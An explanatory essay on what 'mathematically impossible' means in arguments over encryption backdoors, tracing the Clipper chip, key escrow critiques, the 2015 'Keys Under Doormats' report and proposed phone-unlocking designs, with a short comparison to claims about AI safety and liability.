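# Claims of Mathematical Impossibility in Encryption Policy and AI Liability

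## What can it mean to say that mathematics makes something impossible?

An impossibility claim is a statement that something cannot be done at all, offered as a reason for or against a law or a duty. Since the 1990s, opponents of government access to encrypted data have argued that mathematics rules out a means of access that only authorized people can use. Companies and researchers now make a similar argument in disputes over harm done by artificial intelligence, saying that nobody can guarantee that an AI system is safe or free of error. In both disputes, people use "impossible" for claims of very different strength, and they often argue without noticing that they mean different things.

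A well-known case is an exchange in Sydney on 14 July 2017, just after Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister, announced that his government would make technology companies help police read encrypted messages under a warrant. A reporter, whom BuzzFeed identified as Asha McLean of the technology site ZDNet, asked, "Won't the laws of mathematics trump the laws of Australia?" Turnbull called the laws of mathematics "very commendable" but said that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia."

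The remark sounds less strange in the official record, PM Transcripts' *Press Conference with the Attorney-General, Senator the Hon. George Brandis QC* (2017). Turnbull had said that he wanted access "not through back doors" but by the force of law, as police had long had with telephones. He described a backdoor as typically a flaw that a program's developer may not know about. When a reporter raised the case of a company building one on purpose, he declined to speculate. He also said that he was no cryptographer and that the choice of method was "a matter for" the companies. Straight after the mathematics question, someone asked about companies that do not operate in Australia, and he replied that he had just answered that. He seems to have heard the mathematics question as one about who must obey whose laws, and on that reading his answer is close to a truism.

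Critics took the Australian prime minister to be claiming that legislation could override mathematics. Villasenor (2017), in *No, the Laws of Australia Don't Override the Laws of Mathematics*, recalled an 1897 Indiana bill that would have implied a value of 3.2 for pi, which passed the state House but failed in the Senate. Schneier (2017), in *Australia Considering New Law Weakening Encryption*, made the same joke. Techdirt's *Aussie Prime Minister Says The Laws Of Math Don't Apply In Australia* (2017) made the critics' strongest claim, that safe backdoors "violate basic mathematics."

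Yet Villasenor and Schneier went on to object mostly to a backdoor's consequences rather than on mathematical grounds. Villasenor, an engineering professor, accepted that a government could try to mandate a backdoor, but objected that it would threaten civil liberties and weaken cybersecurity, and that users would move to other apps, some from countries beyond the government's reach. Schneier, a security technologist, thought that clever criminals would switch apps and everyone else would be less secure. IFLScience reported the critics as claiming that the government was asking for the impossible unless it weakened encryption enough for outsiders to snoop too, and this conditional claim is easier to defend. The mathematician Tom Leinster (2017), in *Laws of Mathematics “Commendable”*, had no sympathy for Turnbull, but wrote in the discussion under his post that the protection at issue was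 "really the combination of mathematics and technology." One of his readers pointed out that the reporter had used the unlucky phrase first.

### Keys and who holds them

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. *The Crypto Wars*, a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, introduces the idea with the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. That number is the key, and it has only 25 possible values, so an eavesdropper can try them all. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, which is far too many to try.

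With a cipher of this sort, sender and recipient must first share a secret key. Public-key encryption removes that need. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a matching private key, the only key that can decrypt it. British government researchers worked out the idea in 1970, and American academics reinvented it a few years later. Programs often use the public key only to send a short ordinary key, then encrypt the message itself with that key.

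Police care most about who has the keys. If a messaging company holds them, officers can serve it with a warrant. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company relays messages it cannot read. Exceptional access, which critics call a backdoor, is a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data when the law permits. One form is key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the decryption key. A related proposal is client-side scanning, in which software checks content on the user's device before encryption or after decryption.

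Engineers know how to build all of these. A company could start keeping copies of its customers' keys, but its service would then no longer be end-to-end encrypted. End-to-end encryption means that only the two communicating devices hold the keys. This definition doesn't settle whether anyone can build exceptional access *safely*, and people on both sides of the argument have tended to confuse the two points.

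### Four kinds of claim

Some statements about encryption are theorems. The standard example is the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is a string of random letters as long as the message, kept secret and used once. To encrypt STAY with the key PDMJ, the sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each key letter to the message letter in the same position, going back to A after Z. The result is HWMH. An eavesdropper who tries every key will find that PDMJ yields STAY, CLID yields FLEE, and every other four-letter string appears under some key. Since all the keys were equally likely, HWMH reveals nothing about the message except its length.

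In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon defined this property exactly in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. A system has perfect secrecy if, for every message M and every ciphertext C, P(M | C) = P(M), so intercepting the ciphertext does not change the probability an eavesdropper assigns to any message. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. With fewer keys, an eavesdropper could decrypt the ciphertext under each one and rule out every message that never appeared.

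No computer, however fast, will overturn this theorem. But it holds only under its conditions, and someone who uses the same pad twice loses the protection. It also does not limit how many people may hold a copy of the pad, so it is not an argument against key escrow.

Few people use one-time pads, because it is impractical to deliver a secret key as long as everything one will ever send. Everyday encryption uses short keys, so by Shannon's result it cannot have perfect secrecy. Its security depends on a hardness assumption, an unproved but widely believed statement that no efficient method solves a given mathematical problem. For RSA, the best-known public-key system, the problem is factoring. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but working back from 3,233 to 61 and 53 takes longer. Nobody has published a method that would let an ordinary computer factor a 600-digit product in a useful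 time, but nobody has proved that no such method exists.

The large number of possible keys makes this gap easy to miss. Villasenor was right that guessing keys at random is futile, but the number of keys is only an upper bound on a cipher's strength, as Bellovin points out in his slides. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10^26, yet Shannon calculated that roughly 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to single out the solution.

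Several results from 2026 show how such assumptions can weaken. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September Stephen Weis used Anthropic's AI model Claude to adapt factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs), then factored an 896-bit challenge number in ten days with about 30 GPU-years of computing. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents then found two ways to make such attacks cheaper, though keys of 2048 bits and above remained secure. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics under some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. They wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed" and that cryptographic systems earn trust "by surviving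 repeated attempts to break them". The findings did not overturn a theorem, because the security of these systems had been assumed and never proved. A lawmaker can reasonably rely on a hardness assumption, but should expect to revisit it.

Most of what critics told Turnbull was an engineering judgement that nobody can do this safely. Bellovin argues that cryptography is already very hard and that complicating it leads to insecurity. He cites past failures, including at least one attempt to add key escrow to PGP, a program for encrypting email, that made it insecure. He also cites changes meant to make SSL, a protocol for securing web traffic, satisfy American export controls in the 1990s, which caused vulnerabilities that researchers kept finding long afterwards. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, a history of American encryption policy, gives a more structural reason: stored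 keys are a target, and a hacker who reaches the store gets them all.

This is good evidence, but only about designs that people have tried. Foley recounts that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, suggested that a country able to put a man on the moon could build secure access for police. The cryptographer Matt Blaze likened this to saying that we could therefore put a man on the sun. Wray was treating secure access as an unfinished project, while Blaze was treating the obstacle as something nearer to a law of nature. The failures so far make Blaze's view more likely but do not prove it.

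Finally, people say "impossible" when they mean that something costs too much. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in the 1970s, had a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence agency, long denied that trying them all was feasible. In the 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, funded a $250,000 machine that could do it. The mathematics had not changed, but computing had become cheaper. Officials have used this point against the companies. James Comey, Wray's predecessor, told the Senate in 2015 that encryption posed "a business model question" and not really a technological one. He was accusing the companies of saying they could not do something when they preferred not to bear the cost.

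Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, drew a simpler division in *On Doing the Impossible* (2008), an essay on persisting with hard research problems. He noticed that people use "impossible" in two ways: "Mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms" and "I can't see any way to do that." He admitted that all his own uses had been of the second kind. His example of a real proof was about perpetual motion. Because we understand gears, we can show that no arrangement of them that obeys known physics will run for ever.

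Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes this distinction and sets out to show that controlling advanced AI is impossible in the sense of proof. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that an impossibility claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample defeats it.

By this standard, the one-time pad result is a proof. The beliefs that factoring is hard and that nobody can make key escrow safe are only cases of "I can't see any way". Yudkowsky's division leaves out how hard people have looked, which matters for policy. Mathematicians have been trying to break RSA for nearly fifty years, and success would bring fame. Their failure to find a general method carries weight that a company's failure to find one in an afternoon would not. Claims about cost fit neither of his categories, because the speaker sees a way but does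 not want to pay for it.

### Three questions to put to a claim

Knowing what supports a claim does not settle whether it answers the duty in dispute. A perfectly good theorem can be beside the point.

A claim of impossibility may apply to every system or only to a particular one. A company that says it cannot read its users' messages may be right about its own service, but the claim doesn't extend to messaging in general, since other services hold keys and comply with warrants. In AI, Yampolskiy confines his analysis to the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. Proofs of undecidability also need care when applied to a particular product, because they show only that no program can solve a problem in every case.

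*Does the claim rule out perfection, or improvement?* Yampolskiy concludes that researchers can make AI safer but never completely safe. If he is right, nobody can guarantee that a system will never behave in a specified harmful way. Developers could still make harmful behaviour rarer, and a law that requires only reasonable precautions would be unaffected. Yampolskiy thinks partial safety is inadequate where human extinction is at stake, so whether improvement is enough depends partly on the size of the harm. The same distinction weakens some arguments against exceptional access. Every messaging app carries some risk of a flaw, so showing that police access adds risk does not establish that it adds too much.

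*Could the company do it differently, or not do it at all?* End-to-end encryption is a design choice. A provider that cannot hand over messages today could have kept the keys, or could leave a market whose laws it will not meet. Either might be a bad outcome, and Villasenor's point about users moving to other apps is a reason to doubt that police would gain much. But these are arguments about whether an access law is worth its drawbacks, which legislators have to weigh, as Australia's did before passing one at the end of 2018. Likewise, a firm that cannot stop its chatbot from sometimes giving wrong medical advice can have a doctor check the answers, or keep the product out of medicine.

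Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the defendant fell short of what a careful person would have done, and that this caused the harm. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care, so it also covers harm from the residual risk, the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution. The detailed tests for both differ between countries.

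A defendant accused of negligence therefore has much to gain from proving that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. Under strict liability the same proof will usually not help, because the defendant could have chosen not to engage in the activity.

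## Did mathematics defeat key escrow in the 1990s?

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls while letting the government decrypt them with a warrant. Cryptographers, companies and campaigners opposed it. Officials redesigned the plan more than once, and by the end of the decade the government had given up on key escrow. The critics did not claim in their best-known report that mathematics ruled escrow out, and most of the participants whom researchers later interviewed remembered foreign sales as the deciding issue.

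The plan began as a response to a $1,295 attachment for encrypting phone calls that AT&T was about to sell. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) recounts that the device worried the National Security Agency (NSA) so much that it briefed the incoming Clinton team. Officials saw three options, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress had ordered. They could do nothing and perhaps lose the ability to wiretap, or promote weak encryption that would protect nobody well. They chose the third option, which was to promote strong encryption to which the government had spare keys.

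### How the Clipper chip worked

Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid published a detailed account of the key escrow system, *Key Escrowing Today*, in September 1994. Denning was a computer scientist who had reviewed the system for the government, and Smid managed the escrow programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Both callers needed a device with a Clipper chip. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a new 80-bit session key, which the chips used to encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. An 80-bit key has nearly 17 million times as many possible values as the 56-bit key of the older Data Encryption Standard. Escrow did not make the cipher weak, although some opponents assumed it did. The National Research Council pointed out that such schemes were intended to give strong protection against everyone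 except people with authorized access.

Each chip also sent a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field. The block contained the session key, encrypted with an 80-bit key unique to that chip, along with the chip's 32-bit identification number and a 16-bit checksum to detect tampering. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.

The government kept a copy of every chip's unique key, but split it between two agencies. When technicians programmed a chip, their computer generated the chip key and a second random string of the same length. It compared the two bit by bit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. For a four-bit key of 1011 and a random string of 0110, the result is 1101. NIST stored either the random string or the result, and an office in the Treasury Department stored the other. Comparing 0110 with 1101 in the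 same way recovers the key, 1011.

This is a one-time pad in binary. If the random string is truly random, Shannon's proof shows that neither agency can learn anything about the chip key from its own share. Clipper's designers thus used one of cryptography's few real theorems to make escrow safer. But the theorem covers only the stored shares. The complete key existed when the computer made it and would exist again whenever police used it, and no proof could show that the people with access to it at those times were honest.

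To recover a conversation, the authorities would go through these steps:

1. With a court order, agents have the phone company route the suspect's line to a monitoring site.
2. If the call turns out to be encrypted, they run it through a special computer that has the family key. The computer decrypts the access field and displays the chip's identification number.
3. They send that number to both escrow agencies, with a certificate giving the legal authority for the wiretap and its duration. A government lawyer confirms that the wiretap is authorized.
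4. Two officers from each agency take disks from double-locked safes and carry them to the site by hand.
5. The computer combines the two shares into the chip key, decrypts the session key with it, and then decrypts the call. One chip's key is enough for both sides of the conversation, since both used the same session key.
6. When the court order expires, the agents erase the chip key, and the escrow agencies receive confirmation.

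By mid-1994 the agencies had not yet released any keys for a real case. Denning and Smid described the safeguards at length but did not assess how well they would work. Still, the government had shown it could build key escrow. The Justice Department alone bought 9,000 of the AT&T devices, at about $1,000 each.

### The case against it

Use of Clipper was "totally voluntary" under the notice adopting it as a federal standard (Federal Register, 1994), and Congress never made escrow compulsory, though it passed a wiretap law, CALEA, that year. Officials hoped that government purchases would make Clipper the norm. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its phone devices, including models without the chip.

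*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that when NIST asked for comments, it received 320, of which two were favourable. Many of the other commenters did not trust the government to keep the keys, or feared that it would later ban all other encryption. In January 1994 Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, sent President Clinton a letter from more than three dozen cryptographers, security experts and privacy advocates. More than 50,000 people signed the group's online petition, a remarkable number at the time. The petitioners predicted that "privacy protection will be diminished, innovation will be slowed", which are objections to what escrow would do if it worked.

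Later that year Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep Clipper's encryption while shutting the government out.

The 1996 National Research Council study came from a committee of sixteen, thirteen of whom had security clearances. They concluded that the spread of cryptography was "inevitable in the long run" and that existing policy did not meet the country's need for information security. They opposed any law banning a form of encryption inside the United States and wanted looser export controls. But they also recommended that the government explore escrowed encryption for its own uses to better understand how it might work, which a committee that thought escrow was impossible would be unlikely to recommend. They considered escrow untested and did not want it tried first on the whole country.

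### What the 1997 report claimed

In July 1996 the administration proposed that private companies hold the keys, and it began to speak of "key recovery" instead of key escrow. The most influential critique, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997), appeared after this change. Eleven people wrote it, including Blaze, Bellovin, Schneier and two pioneers of public-key encryption, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest. They therefore examined what any system would need to satisfy the government, rather than one particular chip. Police wanted keys within two hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge. They also wanted access to both live communications and stored files, and worldwide adoption of the system.

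Much of the case against key escrow was about scale. There were already more than 800 encryption products, and over 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone. The group expected 100 million internet users by 2000, whose calls, emails and web sessions would generate hundreds of billions of keys. For each request, a recovery centre would have to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the dates, then find the right key, send it securely and keep a record. Nobody had run such a secure system on that scale, and the group judged that building one was "beyond the experience and current competency of the field".

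Stored keys would also be a target, as Foley points out, and a criminal or foreign spy could bribe someone inside a recovery centre instead of breaking in. Splitting the keys, as Clipper did, would reduce this danger but at least double the centre's costs, and the pieces would still have to be combined before police could use them. The group said a global system could cost many billions of dollars and that nobody had yet produced a workable economic model.

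These arguments do not prove mathematically that key escrow is impossible. Abelson and colleagues wrote that the risks and costs might prove unacceptable "even if such infrastructures could be built", which leaves open that someone could build them. They thought it might be possible to run a particular escrow system fairly securely, though often at tremendous cost to its users. They described a simple design in which every product encrypts its session keys with the recovery centre's public key, and granted that it might be possible to *prove* this design secure under certain assumptions. But they considered it among the worst possible designs, because anyone who stole the centre's one private key could read everything.

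Two of their claims come closer to pure logic. One is that systems with key recovery are "inherently less secure" than similar systems without it. Adding a way into a system, while changing nothing else, cannot make it safer against intruders. That is hard to dispute, but it does not show that the added risk is too great.

The other claim concerns forward secrecy. A phone system has this property if stealing the keys to one call does not help anyone decrypt another. Typically the devices create a new key for each call and destroy it afterwards, so there is no key left to steal. If police must be able to decrypt a call a month later, some means of decrypting it has to survive until then. No system can provide both forward secrecy and that ability. The critics had a real impossibility result here, though it follows from the definitions and needs no advanced mathematics. It rules out only the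 combination, so a government could reply that it is willing to give up forward secrecy.

The group ended by calling for public debate on the costs and benefits. A passage from the 1998 edition, reproduced in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*, puts the "onus" on supporters of key recovery to show that its benefits outweigh its risks. The group would not have needed to argue about the burden of proof if it had a proof that key recovery was impossible.

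### Why the policy failed

For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people who had been involved, including former officials, industry lobbyists and privacy campaigners, between January and March 2021. Most gave great weight to industry's fear of losing foreign customers. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the president's inter-agency committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Jarvis and Martin conclude that technical criticism had at most a minor effect. In their view, policymakers could agree that escrow added a weakness and still consider that weakness acceptable.

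The commercial argument was that foreigners would not buy a product if the American government had the keys to it. This argument applies fully to an escrow system without flaws, because such a system would reliably give the American government access.

Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at this argument. He thought the keys for a product sold in Turkey could be stored there, under the control of Turkish courts. That might have reassured Turkish customers, but it would have made the engineering harder. Every country would have needed its own escrow agents and its own way of handling foreign requests, which is the kind of global system that Abelson and colleagues said nobody knew how to secure. The commercial and technical objections were therefore more closely connected than they appear in the interviews, because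 addressing the commercial objection this way would have made the technical problem worse.

The administration tried to persuade other governments to support escrow. At the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, France backed it, and Britain did at first. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil liberties grounds, though Australia's prime minister would demand access to encrypted messages twenty years later. The OECD's 1997 guidelines did not endorse escrow, and Monteiro notes that an attempt to write it into the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, also failed. The European Commission rejected it in October 1997. American companies now had good reason to say that they would be selling escrowed products against foreign products without escrow.

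Export controls had been the government's main source of leverage. American law classed encryption products as munitions and in practice barred the export of most products with keys longer than 40 bits. Many companies found it too expensive to make two versions, so the limit also weakened encryption in the United States. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption, which has 65,536 times as many possible keys as 40-bit encryption, for two years if they committed to building key recovery. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop it, though Jarvis and Martin doubt that all of them meant to deliver it.

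The bargain, which allowed 56-bit exports in return for key recovery plans, was useful only while foreign customers had no other suppliers. In 1993 a software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. By 1999, Kehl and colleagues report, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products. In September 1998 the administration stopped asking for the plans, and a year later it announced the end of nearly all export restrictions on retail products.

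Cheap software hurt the Clipper chip more than it hurt escrow in general. The chip cost $15 to $25, while encryption software cost almost nothing per copy. Partly under pressure from Congress, officials moved to escrow schemes that worked in software. The free email encryption program PGP seems to have mattered less than its fame suggests. Denning told Jarvis and Martin that it had "no impact at all", because most people found it too hard to use.

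Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper. That may be true of the chip, but the government went on promoting escrow for at least three more years. The flaw Blaze found compromised the government's access and did not put callers' secrets at risk. Monteiro notes that nobody found a flaw in Clipper that exposed encrypted data. That is only weak evidence that the system was safe, since few people used it and attackers had little reason to try.

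Even so, Jarvis and Martin probably give the critics too little credit. They approached 55 people and interviewed eleven, who were recalling events from more than twenty years before and in some cases defending their own records. One interviewee, the privacy advocate Jim Dempsey, said that the 1997 report "stopped the government from saying we know what we're doing." The report came out in May 1997, within months of the setbacks in Europe, so either could have caused the policy's collapse late that year. Most likely, lost sales gave politicians a reason to retreat, and the experts made it hard for officials to insist the plan was sound.

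### "Banning encryption is banning mathematics"

Some opponents argued more boldly that no government can ban encryption, because encryption is only mathematics. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* criticized officials for treating the export of "mathematical formulas" like the sale of munitions. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, told Congress in 1996 that trying to stop encryption was like trying to "legislate the tides and the weather".

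The export rules produced some absurd results. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department about a book by Schneier that included the source code of several ciphers. The department allowed him to send the printed book abroad but not a disk with the same code on it. Karn sued and lost. In a similar case in 1996, a federal judge in California held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. If that view prevailed, it would limit what the American government could ban, but the limit would come from the constitution rather than from mathematics, and it would not apply in a country without such a constitution.

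Logan (2017), in *Fog of CryptoWar*, sympathizes with the defenders of encryption but thinks the claim that governments cannot regulate mathematics is one of their worst arguments. It confuses knowing how to encrypt with using encryption. A speed limit does not stop anyone from thinking about driving fast, and it is useful even though many drivers break it. Governments routinely regulate the use of mathematics. An insurer may have to justify its formula for setting premiums, and correct arithmetic is no defence. The National Research Council made a similar distinction in 1996. Its committee thought that export controls could slow the spread of products but not contain knowledge, and added that cryptography may well be the kind of technology that governments regulate for public safety.

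The comparison with speed limits is imperfect, because they make roads safer even if a few drivers ignore them, while a ban on unescrowed encryption would help police only if the people they were investigating obeyed it or were careless. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted in 1994 that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government had the keys. Baker recalled that the NSA instead expected criminals to write their own encryption and make mistakes it could exploit, so it worried mainly about good products from large companies, which a law can regulate. Whether such a ban would be worthwhile depends on who was right about criminals and how much it would burden everyone else.

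The export controls give some idea of the harm that weakening encryption can do. They worked well enough that American companies deliberately built weak encryption into products for foreign customers. In March 2015, fifteen years after the government lifted most of the controls, researchers found that Android and Apple devices and many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys. An attacker could force a connection to use one, crack it within hours, and steal the user's passwords.

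## Has anyone proved that a secure backdoor is impossible?

Nobody has proved that a secure backdoor is impossible. The cryptography of exceptional access is simple, and the most respected critics of the idea have never said otherwise. They object mostly to what would happen once people and organizations had to run such a system, and since 2018 several researchers have tried to design one that meets their objections.

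The question became urgent again in late 2014, when Apple, Google and WhatsApp announced that they would turn on strong encryption by default. A month after Apple's announcement, according to Monteiro, FBI director Comey warned in a speech of "very serious consequences" for law enforcement.

### The easy part

Suppose Alice's phone encrypts a message to Bob, m, with a new key, k, and then encrypts k with Bob's public key. The simplest form of exceptional access, which the 1997 report on key recovery described, takes one more step. The phone encrypts k again with the public key of some authority, and sends three things:

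E(k, m), E(Bob, k), E(authority, k)

The authority can recover k from the third item just as Bob can from the second. If the authority uses 2048-bit RSA, the third item takes up only 256 bytes. Email encryption programs already work this way when a message has several recipients, but here Alice cannot remove the authority as a recipient.

Cryptographers can also show that the extra copy of k does almost no harm as long as the authority's private key stays secret. Imagine replacing Bob's copy of k with an encryption of random junk. An eavesdropper who noticed the difference would have broken Bob's public-key encryption. Now replace the authority's copy with junk too. An eavesdropper who noticed that would have broken the authority's encryption. After both changes, k appears nowhere except in the encryption of the message, so the eavesdropper has to break that cipher without help. Up to a small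 constant factor, the eavesdropper's advantage over guessing is at most

ε(Bob) + ε(authority) + ε(cipher),

where each ε is the best advantage anyone can get against one component. Exceptional access adds one term to the sum, and the term is negligible if the usual hardness assumptions hold.

### The hard part

No one can prove that the authority will keep its private key secret. Unlike Bob's key, which opens only Bob's messages, the authority's key opens everyone's, including any that a spy agency recorded years earlier in the hope of getting the key. If the chance of a theft is 1% a year, the chance over twenty years is about 18%.

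Splitting the key helps, because a technique called threshold decryption lets several offices each do part of a decryption without bringing the pieces together. This addresses one of the complaints in the 1997 report, that the pieces would have to be combined before use. But a criminal who can trick the offices into using the key may not need to steal it. The offices would have to decide thousands of times a year whether a request was genuine. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers posing as police officers. A digital signature can show that a request came from a particular police account, but not that an honest officer was using the account or that any judge who approved it was told the truth.

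A popular app would also have to serve many governments. If fifty governments each had a key to all its traffic, and each had a 1% chance of leaking its key in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 40%. Limiting each government to messages involving its own residents would reduce the damage. But the company would then need to know where every user lived, and someone would have to decide which courts had authority over messages between a user in Norway and one in Turkey.

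### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) used difficulties like these to make the case that critics have relied on ever since. All eleven people who wrote the 1997 report took part, along with four newcomers. American and British officials had said what result they wanted but had not proposed a design, so the group considered what any design would have to do.

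Their first objection was that police access would conflict with current good practice. Many messaging apps now have forward secrecy, which they would have to give up to let police read old messages. Apps also commonly use one temporary key both to encrypt a message and to check that nobody has altered it. Anyone who obtained that key to read a conversation could also forge parts of it, which would make the conversation harder for a prosecutor to use as evidence.

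Access also requires extra code, and any new feature can interact with others in ways programmers did not foresee. The group expected this feature to be harder to test than most because police would use it in secret. Whoever kept the credentials would become a target. As an example, the group cited the US Office of Personnel Management, which was then discovering that hackers had taken the files of millions of federal employees. The group also asked which countries' police would get access, and whether a British company whose app has users in China must give access to the Chinese authorities.

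Built-in access to communications has been misused before. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

The group's conclusion in *Keys Under Doormats* was conditional. In a passage that appears in a notice by Statewatch, a civil liberties organization, the report lists questions that policymakers should want answered and urges legislators to reject exceptional access "absent a concrete technical proposal, and without adequate answers" to those questions. As in 1997, the group put the burden of proof on supporters of access and did not claim to have proved that secure access is impossible.

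Most of this is engineering judgement, except for the conflict with forward secrecy, which applies to every system that must keep old messages readable. The other arguments apply to a general duty to make all communications and stored data available, and are weaker against narrower schemes. For instance, a locked phone held by police raises no forward secrecy problem, because the data is still on the phone and the owner's passcode still opens it.

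Abelson and colleagues argued that access would always add risk and that nobody had shown the added risk to be tolerable. They did not claim that nobody could make access safer. Their report gives legislators reasons not to make companies change their products, but it assumes that companies could change them, so a company could not use it to prove that it was unable to obey an access law.

This left officials waiting for engineers to find a solution, and engineers waiting for officials to propose something specific enough to criticize.

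### Salt Typhoon

Critics' best recent evidence comes from the telephone network. Since 1994 the wiretap law CALEA has required American phone companies to build in a way for police to intercept calls. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other carriers, and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps.

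The FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, confirmed much of this in November. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use those police requests to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. In December CISA advised people at high risk to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the FBI had criticized for ten years.

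The phone company hacks are only limited evidence against secure backdoors. The public evidence does not show that the wiretap systems let the hackers in. Cisco's security researchers reported in 2025 that the intruders had used valid login details to get into Cisco equipment in all but one of the cases they had investigated. Phone companies keep call records for their own purposes, so the hackers could have stolen those without CALEA. Ordinary phone calls are not end-to-end encrypted, so the intrusions were not a test of a system that protects escrowed keys in special hardware.

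They do show that a capable government will target built-in access, and that large companies under a thirty-year-old legal duty could not keep such a government out. This should raise estimates of the chance that an escrow centre will fail, though we can't tell from this evidence by how much.

### Designs for locked phones

In 2018, Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a specific system called CLEAR for accessing locked phones rather than messages. The phone encrypts its own passcode with the manufacturer's public key and stores the result on the phone. Police who have seized the phone and obtained a warrant get the phone to display the encrypted passcode, then send that passcode to the manufacturer, which decrypts it with a closely guarded private key. There is no central store of passcodes to steal, and a thief who obtained the manufacturer's private key would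 still need the phone.

At a presentation of CLEAR, the cryptographer Eran Tromer noticed that a criminal could trick the police into unlocking somebody else's phone, because the design did not check which phone a code had come from. This flaw in one design is no reason to think that every design must fail. The computer scientist Stefan Savage sketched possible repairs but, as Monteiro notes, did not work them into a complete protocol.

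Savage's own design, also from 2018, began with four properties that he thought any acceptable system should have:

- **Non-scalability:** nobody can use it for mass surveillance.
- **Authorization:** the system verifies the legal basis for access.
- **Particularity:** each use opens a single device.
- **Transparency:** the owner gets conspicuous notice.

Like Ozzie, he put the escrowed secret on the phone and required the manufacturer's cooperation. He added a waiting period for which police must physically hold the phone before the mechanism works, so nobody can use it on a phone left unattended for ten minutes. After an unlocking attempt, the phone displays a message when it starts up.

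The main objection to both designs is that the manufacturer's key could be stolen. Savage argued that companies already protect an equally dangerous key, the one they use to sign software updates. A thief with that key could send malicious software to every phone. Matthew Green, a cryptographer and one of the newcomers to the 2015 report, replied that a company uses its signing key perhaps once a month. It would have to unlock phones for the police every day, so more people would need access to the unlocking key. A National Academies report added that a thief with a signing key would still have to mount an attack, whereas an unlocking key opens the phone at once.

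In response, Savage proposed requiring several people to approve each use and keeping records that auditors could check. Mayank Varia, another cryptographer, suggested unlocking phones in batches, on the same schedule as software updates. Monteiro thinks this weakens Green's objection, and it probably does, but police would have to wait for the next batch. In the 1990s, police wanted to get keys remotely, within two hours and without the user's knowledge. Savage's design looks safer largely because it allows none of this.

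How often police would use such a system is also uncertain. The FBI said in 2017 that it had about 7,500 phones it could not open, then reduced the figure to between 1,000 and 2,000. Even 2,000 a year is more than five a day, and local police would add many more, since more than 2,000 American agencies have bought tools for breaking into phones.

### Designs for messages

Messages are harder because police usually want to intercept them remotely, so a designer cannot rely on physical possession of the phone as the safeguard. A 2019 working group of academics and former intelligence and police officials thought access to stored data deserved more discussion, but found no promising approach for communications.

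Charles Wright and Varia suggested in 2018 that encryption should "break a little bit", like the part of a car that crumples in a crash. Their scheme lets anyone recover a message's key, but only by solving a very expensive puzzle. They proposed an entry cost of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, then between a thousand and a million dollars for each message. At those prices, a government could afford to read a few suspects' messages but not everyone's. However, a hostile government could pay too, and would not need a warrant. Wright and Varia relied on the price to keep out everyone but states, and the price would fall if someone found a cheaper way to solve the puzzle.

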